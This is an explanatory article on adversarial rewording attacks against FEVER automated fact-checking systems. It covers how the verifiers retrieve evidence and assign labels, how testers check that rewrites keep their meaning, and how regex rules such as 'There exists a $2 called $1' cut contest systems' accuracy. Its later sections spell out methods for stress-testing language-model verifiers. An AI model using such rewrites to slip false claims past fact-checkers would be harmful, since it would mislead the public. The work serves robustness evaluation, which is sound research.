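# Meaning-preserving rewrites that mislead automated claim verifiers

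## How an automated claim verifier reaches a verdict

An automated claim verifier takes a one-sentence factual claim, looks up evidence for it in a large body of text and returns a verdict. Interest in these programs comes mostly from fact-checking, because there are now too many doubtful statements online for people to check by hand. Much of the research relies on FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia and then checked against it (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Rewording a claim without changing its meaning should not change the verdict, but it often does. Since 2019, researchers have deliberately reworded FEVER claims to find out how much verifiers respond to a claim's wording rather than its content.

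One FEVER claim reads "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". According to Wikipedia, Peter Yates directed the film and D'Antoni produced it, so the correct verdict is "refuted". In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) reworded the claim as "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt". The new version keeps all eight words and adds "There" and "called", and the same Wikipedia sentence refutes both versions. Both are hard to verify because nearly every word of the claim also appears in the sentence that refutes it, and the claim is wrong only about D'Antoni's role.

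### From the claim to the evidence

Most FEVER verifiers work in three stages. They find documents, pick a few sentences from them, and pass those sentences and the claim to an entailment model, which classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or doing neither. The first two stages make up retrieval.

The baseline verifier that Thorne and colleagues released with the dataset uses the simplest version of these stages. It finds documents by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and the fewer documents contain it. Two texts count as similar when they share heavily weighted words, so a match on "Bullitt" counts far more than a match on "is". The baseline also counts pairs of neighbouring words, and the two Bullitt claims differ slightly here because the rewrite loses the pair "Bullitt is" and gains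 "called Bullitt". That should make little difference, since both claims contain the rare name. The baseline keeps the five best-matching documents, ranks their sentences against the claim in the same way and keeps the best five sentences.

The verifier loses much of the evidence before it reaches a verdict. For development-set claims (those held back from training and used for tuning) that can be settled using Wikipedia, the five documents contained a complete set of evidence 55.30% of the time, and the five sentences 44.22%.

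The strongest teams in the 2018 FEVER contest, a public competition on the dataset, instead looked for page titles inside the claim. *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (Nie, Chen and Bansal, 2018) describes the winning entry, which selects a page whenever a word or phrase in the claim matches its title exactly. "Bullitt" matches wherever it appears, so the reworded claim still retrieves the page. But changing a name can prevent a match. *UKP-Athene* (Hanselowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a claim about "Homer Hickman" that lost its page because the title spells the name "Hickam".

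Word order can matter here too. The system of Hanselowski and colleagues treats every noun phrase in the claim as a possible title. Because a film title need not be a noun phrase, it also tries the whole claim and all the words before the main verb. In "Down With Love is a 2003 comedy film", the words before the verb are the title. If the claim is reworded as "There is a 2003 comedy film called Down With Love", the only word before the verb is "There". The system might still find the film's page by searching for the whole claim, but it has lost the most direct way to find it.

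Sentence selection depends more heavily on shared vocabulary. Nie and colleagues looked separately at claims that share fewer than two words with their gold evidence, the sentences chosen by human annotators. These claims made up a little over 12% of the development set. TF-IDF's recall, the share of gold evidence it found, was 51.01% on these claims and 75.65% on the whole set. The recall of a neural network that Nie and colleagues had trained to recognise evidence sentences fell only from 86.79% on the whole set to 81.44% on these claims. A rewrite that replaces the words a claim shares with its evidence should therefore hurt a word-matching selector such as TF-IDF much more than a trained one.

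### From the evidence to the label

The entailment model handles the hardest part of the Bullitt claim. "Directed" and "D'Antoni" both occur in the evidence, and only the sentence structure shows that D'Antoni was not the director. Nie and colleagues report a similar error by their own system. It labeled "Munich is the capital of Germany" SUPPORTED, although the retrieved sentences included one that names Berlin as the capital. They attribute the error to the word "capital", which also appears on Munich's page, where the city is described as the capital of Bavaria. A model that treats a shared word as evidence of agreement may also rely on the familiar form of a claim. Rewording the claim while leaving the evidence unchanged is one way to test this.

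FEVER's annotators labelled a claim SUPPORTED when the sentences they had selected gave strong reason to believe it, REFUTED when those sentences gave stronger reason to think it false, and NOT ENOUGH INFO when nothing in Wikipedia could settle it. Thorne and colleagues avoided "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. They also asked annotators to be cautious. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. Without more explicit evidence, the claim should get NOT ENOUGH INFO. When five annotators labelled the same claims, their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the labels researchers use to score verifiers are therefore debatable even for claims that nobody has reworded.

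Claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO also make training harder because they have no gold evidence to learn from. Thorne and colleagues instead used sentences sampled either from anywhere in Wikipedia or from the page that best matched the claim. With gold evidence for the other two labels, the random sentences gave higher label accuracy (88.00% against 80.82%). In the full pipeline, sentences from the best-matching page gave higher accuracy. Retrieval returns sentences that are related to the claim but do not settle it, and a model trained on random sentences tended to classify these as support or refutation.

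### Label accuracy and the FEVER score

Label accuracy is the share of claims for which the verifier returns the right label, whatever evidence it returned. The FEVER score asks for the evidence as well. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, write the rule out formally. Let y be the right label, ŷ the returned label, Ê the set of returned sentences, and E₁ to Eₖ the gold evidence sets, each of which is enough to settle the claim by itself. Then:

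- a claim counts towards label accuracy if ŷ = y;
- a claim counts towards the FEVER score if ŷ = y and, in addition, either y is NOT ENOUGH INFO or Ê contains every sentence of at least one Eᵢ.

Each score is the number of claims that count, divided by the number of claims.

Thorne and Vlachos illustrate evidence sets with the claim "Lily James has been on TV", which is SUPPORTED. One gold set is a single sentence saying that she began her career in the British television series *Just William*. Another combines a sentence from one page saying that she had a part in *Downton Abbey* with a sentence from another page saying that *Downton Abbey* is a television series. If a verifier returns SUPPORTED with only the sentence about her part in *Downton Abbey*, the claim counts towards label accuracy because the label is right, but it adds nothing to the FEVER score because neither evidence set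 is complete.

On the original test set, the baseline has a label accuracy of 50.91% but a FEVER score of only 31.87%. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of its failures by hand. In 58.27% of them, retrieval had found no correct evidence, and in 13.84% the entailment model had misjudged sufficient evidence. In 21.85%, the verifier had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed. A drop in the FEVER score after a rewrite can therefore come from retrieval, the entailment model or gaps in the gold evidence.

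A verifier that labels every claim NOT ENOUGH INFO scores 33.33% on both measures, because the test set has equal numbers of the three labels and this label needs no evidence.

### How annotators wrote the claims

FEVER claims are worded more narrowly than the claims people make in the world, largely because of how annotators wrote them. Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators saw one randomly chosen sentence at a time and wrote claims from it, each stating a single fact about the page's subject. The guidelines required them to name that subject directly, with no "he" or "the country", and ruled out hedges such as "might be". So that claims would not merely simplify the source sentence, annotators could also use the first sentences of pages it linked to. For instance, an annotator given a sentence about India's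 neighbours could use the entry for China to write that India shares a border with the world's most populous country.

The annotator then altered each claim in up to six ways: rephrasing it, negating it, replacing part of it with something similar, replacing part of it with something dissimilar, making it more specific and making it more general. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" was rephrased as "President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom". Annotators found it hard to negate a claim without just adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to highlight that word and discourage this. In a separate task, an annotator who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim and selected the evidence. The finished claims average 9.4 words, counting each punctuation mark as a word.

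Thorne and Vlachos later counted pairs of neighbouring words in the training claims and found "is a", "an American", "was born", "directed by" and "starred in" among the most frequent. They hypothesize that annotators, writing many short texts to order, reused a common set of constructions. The source material probably contributed, since Wikipedia openings tend to say what a thing is, or when and where a person was born, and a single fact about a named subject fits most easily into the form "X is a Y". Malon (2019), in *Team Papelo*, also noticed so many film questions in the development set that he added a special search for pages whose title ends in "(film)".

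These patterns recur often in FEVER's 145,449 training claims, more than half of which are labeled SUPPORTED. Based on this observation, Thorne and Vlachos hand-wrote rules that turn sentence structures common in the training data into rare ones. One of these rules produced the Bullitt rewrite.

### The systems that researchers tested

The 2019 tests used the four best systems from the 2018 contest and two baselines. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) briefly describes all four contest systems.

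- UNC, the winner, joins its selected sentences into one text and classifies them with a modified ESIM, a neural network that aligns the words of the claim with the words of the evidence.
- UCL looks for page titles in the claim, picks sentences by shared words and by their position on the page, judges each sentence separately and combines the verdicts with a small network.
- Athene, the system of Hanselowski and colleagues, runs the claim through an ESIM once with each of its five sentences and pools the results before choosing a label.
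- Papelo, which is Malon's system, reads up to fifty sentences from each retrieved page, one at a time, with a transformer network that OpenAI had pretrained on books, and returns SUPPORTED if any one of them supports the claim.
- The first baseline is the TF-IDF pipeline described above, with an entailment model called decomposable attention that compares aligned words in the claim and the evidence.
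- The second baseline keeps the same retrieval and replaces decomposable attention with an ESIM that uses ELMo, a method of representing each word according to its context.

In their 2019 comparison, Thorne and colleagues list the contest systems by model name, with UNC as NSMN, UCL as HexaF, Athene as Enhanced ESIM and Papelo as Transformer. Evidence recall is the share of claims needing evidence for which a system returned a complete set. The scores below are for the unaltered claims of the 2018 contest.

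| System | Label accuracy | FEVER score | Evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC | 68.21% | 64.21% | 70.91% |
| UCL | 67.62% | 62.52% | 82.84% |
| Athene | 65.46% | 61.58% | 85.19% |
| Papelo | 61.08% | 57.36% | 50.02% |
| First baseline | 48.84% | 27.45% | 47.87% |

Papelo's recall is low, but its precision is very high. Of the sentences it returned, 92.18% were gold evidence, compared with 42.27% for UNC. Its entailment model also filters sentences, so a sentence that the model fails to connect with the claim drops out of the evidence. Papelo also never combines two sentences, so it could not produce the two-sentence proof about Lily James.

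In 2019 the organisers held a second contest, FEVER 2.0, in which "builders" submitted verifiers, "breakers" each submitted up to 1,000 new claims meant to make the verifiers fail, and "fixers" tried to correct those failures. In *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) ranked the breakers by potency, a measure of how many errors an attack causes, reduced for faulty claims. They found that every verifier had a lower FEVER score on the breakers' claims.

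### What has changed since 2019

While these tests were under way, the field was already moving to transformers pretrained on large bodies of text. The FEVER 2.0 entry DOMLIN used one of these, Google's BERT, both to select sentences and to judge them. It reached a FEVER score of 68.46% on the original test set, about four points above UNC. *BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification* (2019) reports that the highest FEVER score at the time belonged to DREAM, which reasons over a graph and builds on two newer models related to BERT.

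Many verifiers now give the claim and the retrieved passages to a large language model, which writes a verdict, often without any special training on FEVER. Without that training, the model is less likely to learn that claims of the form "X is a Y" usually go with a certain label. The verifier still searches using the words of the claim, so a rewrite that keeps the search from finding the right page will mislead it unless the model can judge the claim without that page. The performance drops that researchers published in 2019 were for much smaller networks trained on FEVER's sentences. Estimating how much the same rewrites would affect a verifier built in 2026 requires running the test again.

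## Deciding whether a rewritten claim still says the same thing

A changed verdict counts against a verifier only if the correct verdict stayed the same. Before a test, the tester therefore has to work out how each rewritten claim relates to its original. The two may mean the same thing, they may differ in meaning but happen to get the same label from the available evidence, or one may imply the other but not the reverse.

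### Same meaning, same label and one-way consequence

Two claims have the same meaning when each follows from the other, so that no situation makes one true and the other false. The Bullitt claim and its "There is a movie" version meet this standard, so both should get the same label whatever the evidence is.

Sharing a label is a much weaker relation because it depends on one particular piece of evidence. Wikipedia's sentence about *Bullitt* supports both "Bullitt is an American film" and "Peter Yates directed Bullitt", though neither claim follows from the other. The difference is obvious here, but smaller shifts in meaning are easy to miss. Thorne and Vlachos call some of their rules "entailment preserving", meaning only that the original evidence still leads to the original label under FEVER's definitions. Because they changed only the claims, they did not have to annotate new evidence.

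FEVER's annotators deliberately rewrote claims so that the implication ran only one way. A more specific claim had to imply the original, and a more general claim had to follow from the original. For "Barack Obama toured the UK", the guidelines of Thorne and colleagues give a state visit to London as the more specific claim and a visit to "a country in the EU" as the more general one. The general claim follows only because the UK was in the EU when they wrote the example. Many implications depend on such background facts, so people who judge rewrites need to agree on which facts to hold fixed.

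Even a rephrasing can follow from the original claim without the original following from it. In the guidelines' rephrasing of the Obama claim, "toured" became "visited some places in". Touring a country implies visiting some places in it, but a president who flies in for two meetings has visited some places without touring the country.

### When a consequence runs only one way

Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020), in *DeSePtion*, changed the dates in FEVER claims to test whether verifiers can reason about time. For example, they replaced "in 2001" with "before 2008". If the event took place in 2001, both versions are true and should be labeled SUPPORTED.

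Now suppose the event took place in 2003. The evidence refutes the original, which gives the wrong year, and supports the rewrite, because 2003 is before 2008. A verifier that answers REFUTED and then SUPPORTED is right both times. A tester who copied the old label onto the new claim would count the second answer as an error and might conclude that the verifier was reacting to wording. If the event took place in 2010, both versions are false, so the original label still applies. If the evidence shows only that the event happened some time before 2005, the correct label is NOT ENOUGH INFO for the original and SUPPORTED for the rewrite.

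The same reasoning applies whenever the implication runs only one way. The rewrite is weaker if it follows from the original and stronger if it implies the original.

| Right label of the original | Right label of a weaker rewrite | Right label of a stronger rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED | any of the three |
| REFUTED | any of the three | REFUTED |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | SUPPORTED or NOT ENOUGH INFO | REFUTED or NOT ENOUGH INFO |

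FEVER's labels require only strong reason to believe or disbelieve a claim, not proof, but the table still holds. A claim is at least as probable as any claim that implies it, so strong reason to believe "in 2001" is at least as strong a reason to believe "before 2008".

One-way rewrites are therefore usable if the tester weakens only supported claims and strengthens only refuted ones. Any other one-way rewrite needs to be checked against the evidence again. For example, Hidey and colleagues took the false claim that *Artpop* was Lady Gaga's second consecutive number-one record in the United States "in 2009" and changed the date to "before 2010". The new claim is weaker but still REFUTED, because Gaga only began planning the album in 2011. A tester could not tell from the two claims alone that the label still held.

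Rewriting the same date as "4 years before 2005" keeps the meaning, because that is still 2001, while "in the first decade of the 21st century" gives another weaker version of the claim.

Dataset conventions can also determine which of two claims is weaker. FEVER's annotators agreed that someone who won five Academy Awards also won three, so evidence of five awards supports both claims. To a reader who takes "three" to mean exactly three, the claims contradict each other. The guidelines also told annotators to ignore differences in tense that do not affect the meaning, so "Neil Armstrong is an astronaut" can be SUPPORTED although he is dead. With a date added, as in "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013", the claim can be REFUTED. Since the gold labels are based on these conventions, a tester who uses the labels has to use the conventions too.

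### Whether any evidence could tell the two versions apart

Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had a large language model reword claims from scientific papers, which verifiers then checked against a table or figure. Four researchers judged whether each rewrite kept the factual meaning. When they could not decide, they had to consider whether any possible evidence would support one version and not the other. If so, the meaning counted as changed.

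Two claims pass this test if they would get the same label given any imaginable evidence, not just the evidence at hand. Passing it amounts to having the same meaning. "Before 2008" fails as a rewrite of "in 2001" because evidence that gives the year as 2003 would support only "before 2008".

In their guidelines, Wu and colleagues apply the test to several pairs. Changing "20% better" to "20.0001% better" fails, since the evidence might show exactly 20%. Changing it to "approximately 20% better" also fails, because more values would make the claim true. Calling the method "fantastic" passes, because no evidence could distinguish a fantastic method from an ordinary one.

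Rejecting 20.0001% follows from the test and spares annotators from arguing about how small a difference has to be before it stops mattering. It does look pedantic, since few tables print that many decimals. The tester also throws away some rewrites that no reader would tell apart from the original, but those are easy to replace.

The guidelines also allow a change from "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms", reasoning that only the tone has shifted. This seems inconsistent with the test itself. If a table shows method A beating method B on four datasets and losing on a fifth, it refutes the claim that A consistently outperforms B, but "arguably outperforms" remains defensible. Although authors often write "consistently" for emphasis, much as they might write "fantastic", the word also has a sense that a table can confirm or refute, and the verifier's job is to compare the claim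 with the table. The change would be easier to defend if the original had said only "outperforms", because the rewrite would then add a hedge without removing a checkable word.

In one of the study's rewrites, the language model changed "consistent improvement" to "seemingly consistent improvement", which keeps the checkable wording. In another, it changed the claim that a model "excelled in Writing" to "attains peak performance on writing tasks". This rewrite fails to preserve the claim, because a table in which the model does very well but a rival does slightly better would support the original and not the rewrite.

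People disagree about such cases even with written guidelines. The annotators in the study saw the two versions side by side with the changed words highlighted, and did not know which kind of rewriting had produced the new one. They judged the meaning preserved in 81.8% of 391 judgments. Two annotators judged the same claim in 109 cases and agreed in 78.9% of them. That sounds high, but 83.0% of these judgments were "same meaning", and two people giving that answer at random at that rate would agree about 71.8% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). Fleiss's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators used:

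(78.9 − 71.8) / (100 − 71.8) ≈ 0.25

Wu and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the lopsided answers. They also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.71, which estimates chance agreement differently. The kappa is more useful to someone trying to find the faulty rewrites. The percentages imply that both annotators saw a change of meaning in only 7 of the 109 claims and disagreed on 23. Individual annotators found a change in 4.7% to 32.7% of the claims they judged. They did not all judge the same claims, so chance may explain part of that gap, but relying on a single annotator is still a considerable risk.

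### What FEVER requires of a claim

A rewrite can keep the meaning and still be unusable, because FEVER also has rules about form. The guidelines of Thorne and colleagues limit a claim to a single fact about a named subject and require correct capitals in names, but they allow small variations such as "River Amazon" for "Amazon River". Numbers may appear in any normal English format, including words for small quantities. Annotators in the labelling task had to skip claims that were ungrammatical, misspelt or fixable by a very minor change. They could also flag claims that relied on words like "many", "several" or "famous", for which no evidence sets a clear threshold.

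Under these rules, annotators building the dataset found typing errors in 2.11% of the claims, and Thorne and colleagues excluded another 6.63% as too vague or ambiguous, including "Sons of Anarchy premiered."

A claim must name its subject, so a rewrite that replaces the name with a pronoun does not qualify. "It is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is true of some films and false of others, so it does not mean the same thing as the claim about *Bullitt* unless the reader already knows what "it" refers to. In their 2019 comparison of attacks, Thorne and colleagues also note that the verifier needs the name to find the evidence. A wrong verdict on such a claim would therefore reveal nothing about how the verifier handles wording.

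A pronoun is harmless when the sentence still includes the name it refers to. An early version of the Bullitt rewrite by Thorne and Vlachos reads "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt". A strict annotator might still object to the comma that joins two complete sentences. The later version has neither the pronoun nor that comma.

Swapping two letters rarely changes what a sentence means, and most misspelt claims would pass the any-possible-evidence test. Researchers have used such swaps against translation systems and text classifiers. Thorne and colleagues note that the swaps barely reduce people's accuracy, but they exclude these attacks because deliberate typing errors make a claim incorrect by FEVER's definition. A verifier for social media posts would have to cope with misspellings, so testing for them is reasonable, but the results should be reported separately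 from those for rewording.

Hedged rewrites break the rules in both respects. FEVER does not allow hedges, and adding one usually weakens the claim as well.

### Checking a batch of rewrites

Automatic paraphrase generators make enough mistakes that their output should be checked before use. Thorne and Vlachos and, later, Thorne and colleagues collected error rates that earlier researchers had reported. For a generator that Iyyer and colleagues published in 2018, between 17.7% and 22.3% of the outputs were not paraphrases, and between 14.0% and 19.3% were ungrammatical. In a pilot study of 20 examples from another generator, by Zhao and colleagues, people rated 19% as not similar to the original and 14% as ungrammatical. The remaining 81% may not all mean the same as the originals, because, as Thorne and Vlachos point out, similarity does not guarantee equivalence. For example, "in 2001"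 and "in 2003" are very similar phrases but refer to different years.

The share of rewrites that people accept also depends on the task. Crowdworkers accepted 86.6% of the replacement rules that Ribeiro and colleagues generated for sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is favourable), but only 43.5% of those for answering questions about images. Thorne and colleagues expect a high risk of invalid rewrites in fact verification too, because a subtle change in meaning can change the label.

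**Translation probability** is the cheapest filter. Thorne and colleagues produced some of their paraphrases by translating a claim into another language and back. They then divided the probability that the translation model would turn the original x into the paraphrase x″ by the probability that it would return x unchanged:

P(x″ | x) / P(x | x)

A low ratio suggests that the paraphrase has drifted from the original. Unexpectedly, a very high ratio was also a bad sign, because the translation model gave extremely high probabilities to some nonsensical sentences full of repeated words. Thorne and colleagues therefore ranked all the paraphrases by this ratio and discarded the top and bottom quarters. When they read a sample of the remaining claims, most were still faulty. The ratio measures how readily the model would produce a wording, and the model can readily produce a common synonym in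 the wrong sense.

**Entailment tests in both directions** come closer to the definition of same meaning. The tester gives an entailment model the original as evidence and the rewrite as the claim, then swaps them. The pair is kept only if the model finds support both times. "In 2001" and "before 2008" should pass in one direction and fail in the other, which also shows the tester which column of the table above applies. But the entailment model is the same kind of program as the one under test, and it can be poor on sentences unlike its training data. When Thorne and colleagues applied a model trained on a general collection of sentence pairs to FEVER claims with gold evidence, it got 38.54% of the labels right. That is barely better than guessing and less than half the accuracy of the same type of network trained on FEVER.

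Current models are far better, but the filter may still misjudge the same constructions as the verifier. It will then discard good rewrites that would have exposed the verifier's errors, and the verifier will look more robust than it is. Choosing a filter unrelated to the verifier reduces this risk. Neither direction of the test checks grammar.

Simple rules can catch known faults. Wu and colleagues flagged any rewrite that put a hedge such as "roughly" directly or almost directly before a number, a unit or a comparison. This caught 26.3% of the rewrites that they had asked the language model to write in a cautious tone. Annotators still saw a change of meaning in 21.9% of their judgments of cautious rewrites that passed the rule.

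**Blind human annotation**, in which annotators do not know which method produced a claim, has to come last because it is the only check that shows how well the others worked. In their 2019 comparison, Thorne and colleagues annotated about 100 claims from each attack, judging whether each claim was grammatical and whether its new label fitted the original evidence. This procedure can miss a change of meaning that leaves the label correct. If the evidence mentions seven Academy Awards, a rewrite that changes "won five" to "won three" passes because both claims are SUPPORTED. Annotators can catch such cases by comparing the two claims before they see any evidence and judging the label afterwards.

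Some of the faults found in rewritten claims will have been in FEVER from the start. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 of its claims, 4 had the wrong label and about 3% had mistakes in the claim itself that nobody had flagged. Including some original claims in the sample lets the tester separate these faults from the ones that rewriting introduced.

If 90 of 100 sampled claims are sound, the true share in the whole batch could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, and the tester still does not know which of the unread claims are faulty. For claims in which a program had replaced individual words, Hidey and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the ungrammatical and wrongly labelled ones by hand. Their whole collection had 1,000 claims, while the attacks Thorne and colleagues compared produced tens of thousands.

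## Rewriting sentence patterns with hand-written rules

A tester who writes rewriting rules by hand can do most of the checking for preserved meaning once per rule instead of once per claim. If "There is a Y called X" means the same as "X is a Y" for every X and Y, a program can apply the rule to thousands of claims without anyone reading them all. Thorne and Vlachos tested the 2018 contest systems this way. Their rules are simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so also shows for which X and Y the rules fail.

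### From a frequent word pair to a rule

Each frequent word pair in FEVER's training claims points to a sentence form: "is a" to "X is a Y", and "directed by" to "X was directed by Y". Thorne and Vlachos also list "X died in Y" and "X was born in Y". The method has five steps:

1. Count the pairs of neighbouring words in the training claims and keep the most frequent.
2. Write a pattern that matches claims containing one of these pairs.
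3. Write a template that says the same thing with a sentence structure that is rare in the training claims.
4. Run the pattern over claims from another part of the dataset and fill in the template for every match.
5. Give each new claim the evidence and the label of the claim it came from.

The last step is where a bad rule does its damage, because every claim the rule produces may then carry a wrong label.

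The patterns are regular expressions, a notation for describing text. In this notation, `(.+)` matches any run of characters and stores it. In the template, `$1` stands for the first stored piece and `$2` for the second.

Thorne and Vlachos wrote 65 rules, and only 23 of them keep the claim's label. Another 19 negate the claim, for example by turning "X was an Y" into "X was not an Y". The remaining 23 both negate the claim and change its structure, as in "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y". Negating a claim switches its label between SUPPORTED and REFUTED. *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (Thorne, 2022) lists the rules in an appendix.

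### Two rules worked by hand

One rule has the pattern `(.+) is a (.+)` and the template `There exists a $2 called $1`, where `$1` and `$2` are the text before and after "is a". It turns "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into "There exists a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt". The evidence sentence, which names Peter Yates as the director, still refutes the claim, so the label stays REFUTED.

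Many FEVER claims end in a full stop, which the second `(.+)` would capture along with the words. Unless the program removes it first, the full stop will end up in the middle of the new sentence.

Another rule matches "X was directed by Y" and uses the template `$2 is the director of $1`, which turns "Bullitt was directed by Peter Yates" into "Peter Yates is the director of Bullitt". The evidence supports both sentences, so the new claim keeps the label SUPPORTED.

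The pattern for this second rule makes "was" optional, so a tester who copies it should check how it handles claims without that word. The earlier claim about D'Antoni, for example, has "directed by" after "movie". If the pattern matches there, the rule stores "Bullitt is a movie" as the first piece and produces the ungrammatical "Phillip D'Antoni is the director of Bullitt is a movie".

Neither rule always preserves meaning. "X is a Y" is about one particular thing, whereas "There exists a Y called X" is true if anything of that name is a Y. The difference hardly matters for *Bullitt*. It matters more for the FEVER claim "Trouble with the Curve is a cat", an example in *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025). A sentence saying that *Trouble with the Curve* is a film is good reason to reject this claim. The rule would turn the claim into "There exists a cat called Trouble with the Curve",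 which could be true even though a film has the same name. A strict annotator would label the new claim NOT ENOUGH INFO, but the rule keeps the old label. FEVER has many such claims because its guidelines asked annotators to replace part of a claim with something dissimilar.

The director rule can make a claim stronger. Jennifer Lee directed *Frozen* with Chris Buck, so "Frozen was directed by Jennifer Lee" is true, but "Jennifer Lee is the director of Frozen" suggests that she directed it alone. An annotator following FEVER's lenient conventions would probably still accept the rewritten claim, but a verifier could reasonably give it a lower score.

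### How many claims the rules changed

Thorne and Vlachos ran the rules on 9,999 development claims. At least one pattern matched 2,708 of them, or 27%, and the rules produced 29,495 new claims from these. Both figures cover all 65 rules, so the number of label-preserving rewrites is smaller.

That comes to about eleven new claims for each original. They share a subject, a piece of evidence and often most of their words, so a verifier that misunderstands one is likely to misunderstand several. The 29,495 claims therefore provide much less information than the same number of unrelated claims. Anyone repeating the test can allow for this by averaging the results for each original claim first, then averaging across the originals.

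Only 15% of the new claims have the label NOT ENOUGH INFO, because Thorne and Vlachos did not negate claims with that label. If Wikipedia does not show whether a person was born in Leeds, it usually does not show whether they were born elsewhere either.

### How far the scores fell

The table gives results for the label-preserving rules alone, with each system finding its own evidence. "Before" is the score on the original claims that the rules matched, and "after" is the score on the rewrites.

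| System | Label accuracy before | Label accuracy after | Points lost | FEVER score before | FEVER score after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC | 71.91% | 51.19% | 20.72 | 68.69% | 48.21% | 20.48 |
| UCL | 78.24% | 56.75% | 21.49 | 72.32% | 50.25% | 22.07 |
| Athene | 68.60% | 40.32% | 28.28 | 64.85% | 35.40% | 29.45 |
| Papelo | 74.00% | 58.61% | 15.39 | 71.99% | 57.21% | 14.78 |
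| Baseline with decomposable attention | 52.42% | 43.89% | 8.53 | 27.63% | 20.11% | 7.52 |
| Baseline with ESIM | 52.50% | 43.52% | 8.98 | 33.61% | 22.91% | 10.70 |

Two of these differences do not match the original paper. Thorne and Vlachos report a 30.45-point loss in Athene's FEVER score, but the scores they give differ by 29.45. Their text also gives Papelo's loss in FEVER score as 15.39, which is its loss in label accuracy.

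All six systems did worse, and the four contest systems lost between a fifth and two fifths of their correct labels. Athene mostly answered SUPPORTED on the rewritten claims. Papelo still recognised many supported claims but otherwise tended to answer NOT ENOUGH INFO. That label needs no evidence, so falling back on it helps keep the FEVER score up. Papelo's small loss is therefore weak evidence that it understood the new sentences better than the other systems did.

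Before rewriting, most of the systems scored only slightly higher on the matched claims than on FEVER claims overall. UNC had a label accuracy of 69.73% on all 9,999 development claims, about two points below its score on the claims that the label-preserving rules matched. UCL and Athene show similar gaps, and Papelo did slightly worse on the matched claims. If the rewrites had only removed an advantage on familiar forms, the systems should have dropped to about their usual scores, but they fell far below them. The rewrites must therefore have been harder than the mixture of wordings that human annotators had produced, which includes many rephrased claims. This fits the purpose of the rules, since Thorne and Vlachos aimed for structures missing from the training data. The losses probably exaggerate what would happen if a person reworded the same claims naturally, since few people would write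 "There exists a movie".

UCL's figures also need caution because the version that Thorne and Vlachos tested was trained on the development data as well, so its training may have included some of the original claims with their labels. Rewording a claim would remove that advantage even if the system handled unusual sentences well. UCL's label accuracy was 76.65% on the development claims and 67.62% on the unseen claims of the 2018 contest. Papelo's gap was larger, at 75.60% and 61.08%, although Thorne and Vlachos say that only UCL trained on the development data. They do not explain Papelo's gap.

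The baselines' accuracy fell less partly because it was already low. Each baseline mislabeled nearly half the claims before they were rewritten, often because it lacked the right evidence, and rewriting a claim that was already mislabeled can't lower accuracy further.

### Why the range of 11 to 29 points is misleading

Thorne and Vlachos summarise their results as a loss of between 11.32 and 29.16 points in label accuracy, the range people tend to quote. It combines all 65 rules, including the 42 that negate the claim, so it mixes cases where the verifier missed a change in meaning with cases where it changed its answer to a claim that had only been reworded. Measuring the effect of rewording requires separate results for the second kind of error.

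For the four contest systems, the points of label accuracy lost were:

| System | Label-preserving rules | Simple negation | Negation with new structure | All rules, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC | 20.72 | 21.82 | 30.75 | 22.05 |
| UCL | 21.49 | 25.54 | 32.40 | 23.19 |
| Athene | 28.28 | 14.57 | 18.21 | 29.16 |
| Papelo | 15.39 | 25.67 | 39.25 | 19.02 |

Athene lost most on rewrites that kept a claim's meaning, and Papelo lost most on rewrites that changed it. The combined column does not show this difference, and it gives Athene a larger loss than any single group of rules does. That is possible because Thorne and Vlachos randomly discarded claims to make the three labels equally common for the combined figures, but not for the separate ones.

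The separate columns are not fully comparable either. A negated claim is always labeled SUPPORTED or REFUTED, so a system that mostly answers SUPPORTED, as Athene did, still gets many of them right. It makes more errors when some of the claims are NOT ENOUGH INFO. Papelo tends to answer NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is always wrong for a negated claim.

Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, confuse the groups of rules when they name Papelo and Athene as the systems that these rules hurt most. The label-preserving rules hurt Athene most and Papelo least of the four systems. Papelo was hurt most by negated claims.

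Thorne and colleagues repeated the test on another 9,999 claims with 61 rules, 19 of which preserve the label. The rules produced 21,348 new claims, and label accuracy fell by 9.05 to 30.72 points. These figures also combine the two kinds of rule, but Thorne and colleagues report that every system except Athene lost less on the label-preserving rewrites than on the negated ones, which agrees with the earlier results.

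### How rules go wrong

In the best-known faulty rewrite, a rule for "X is a Y" sentences turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". The original is about a person's star sign, but the rewrite means that somebody is named "Chinatown's producer". The rule works when the words before "is a" are a name, but here they are a description.

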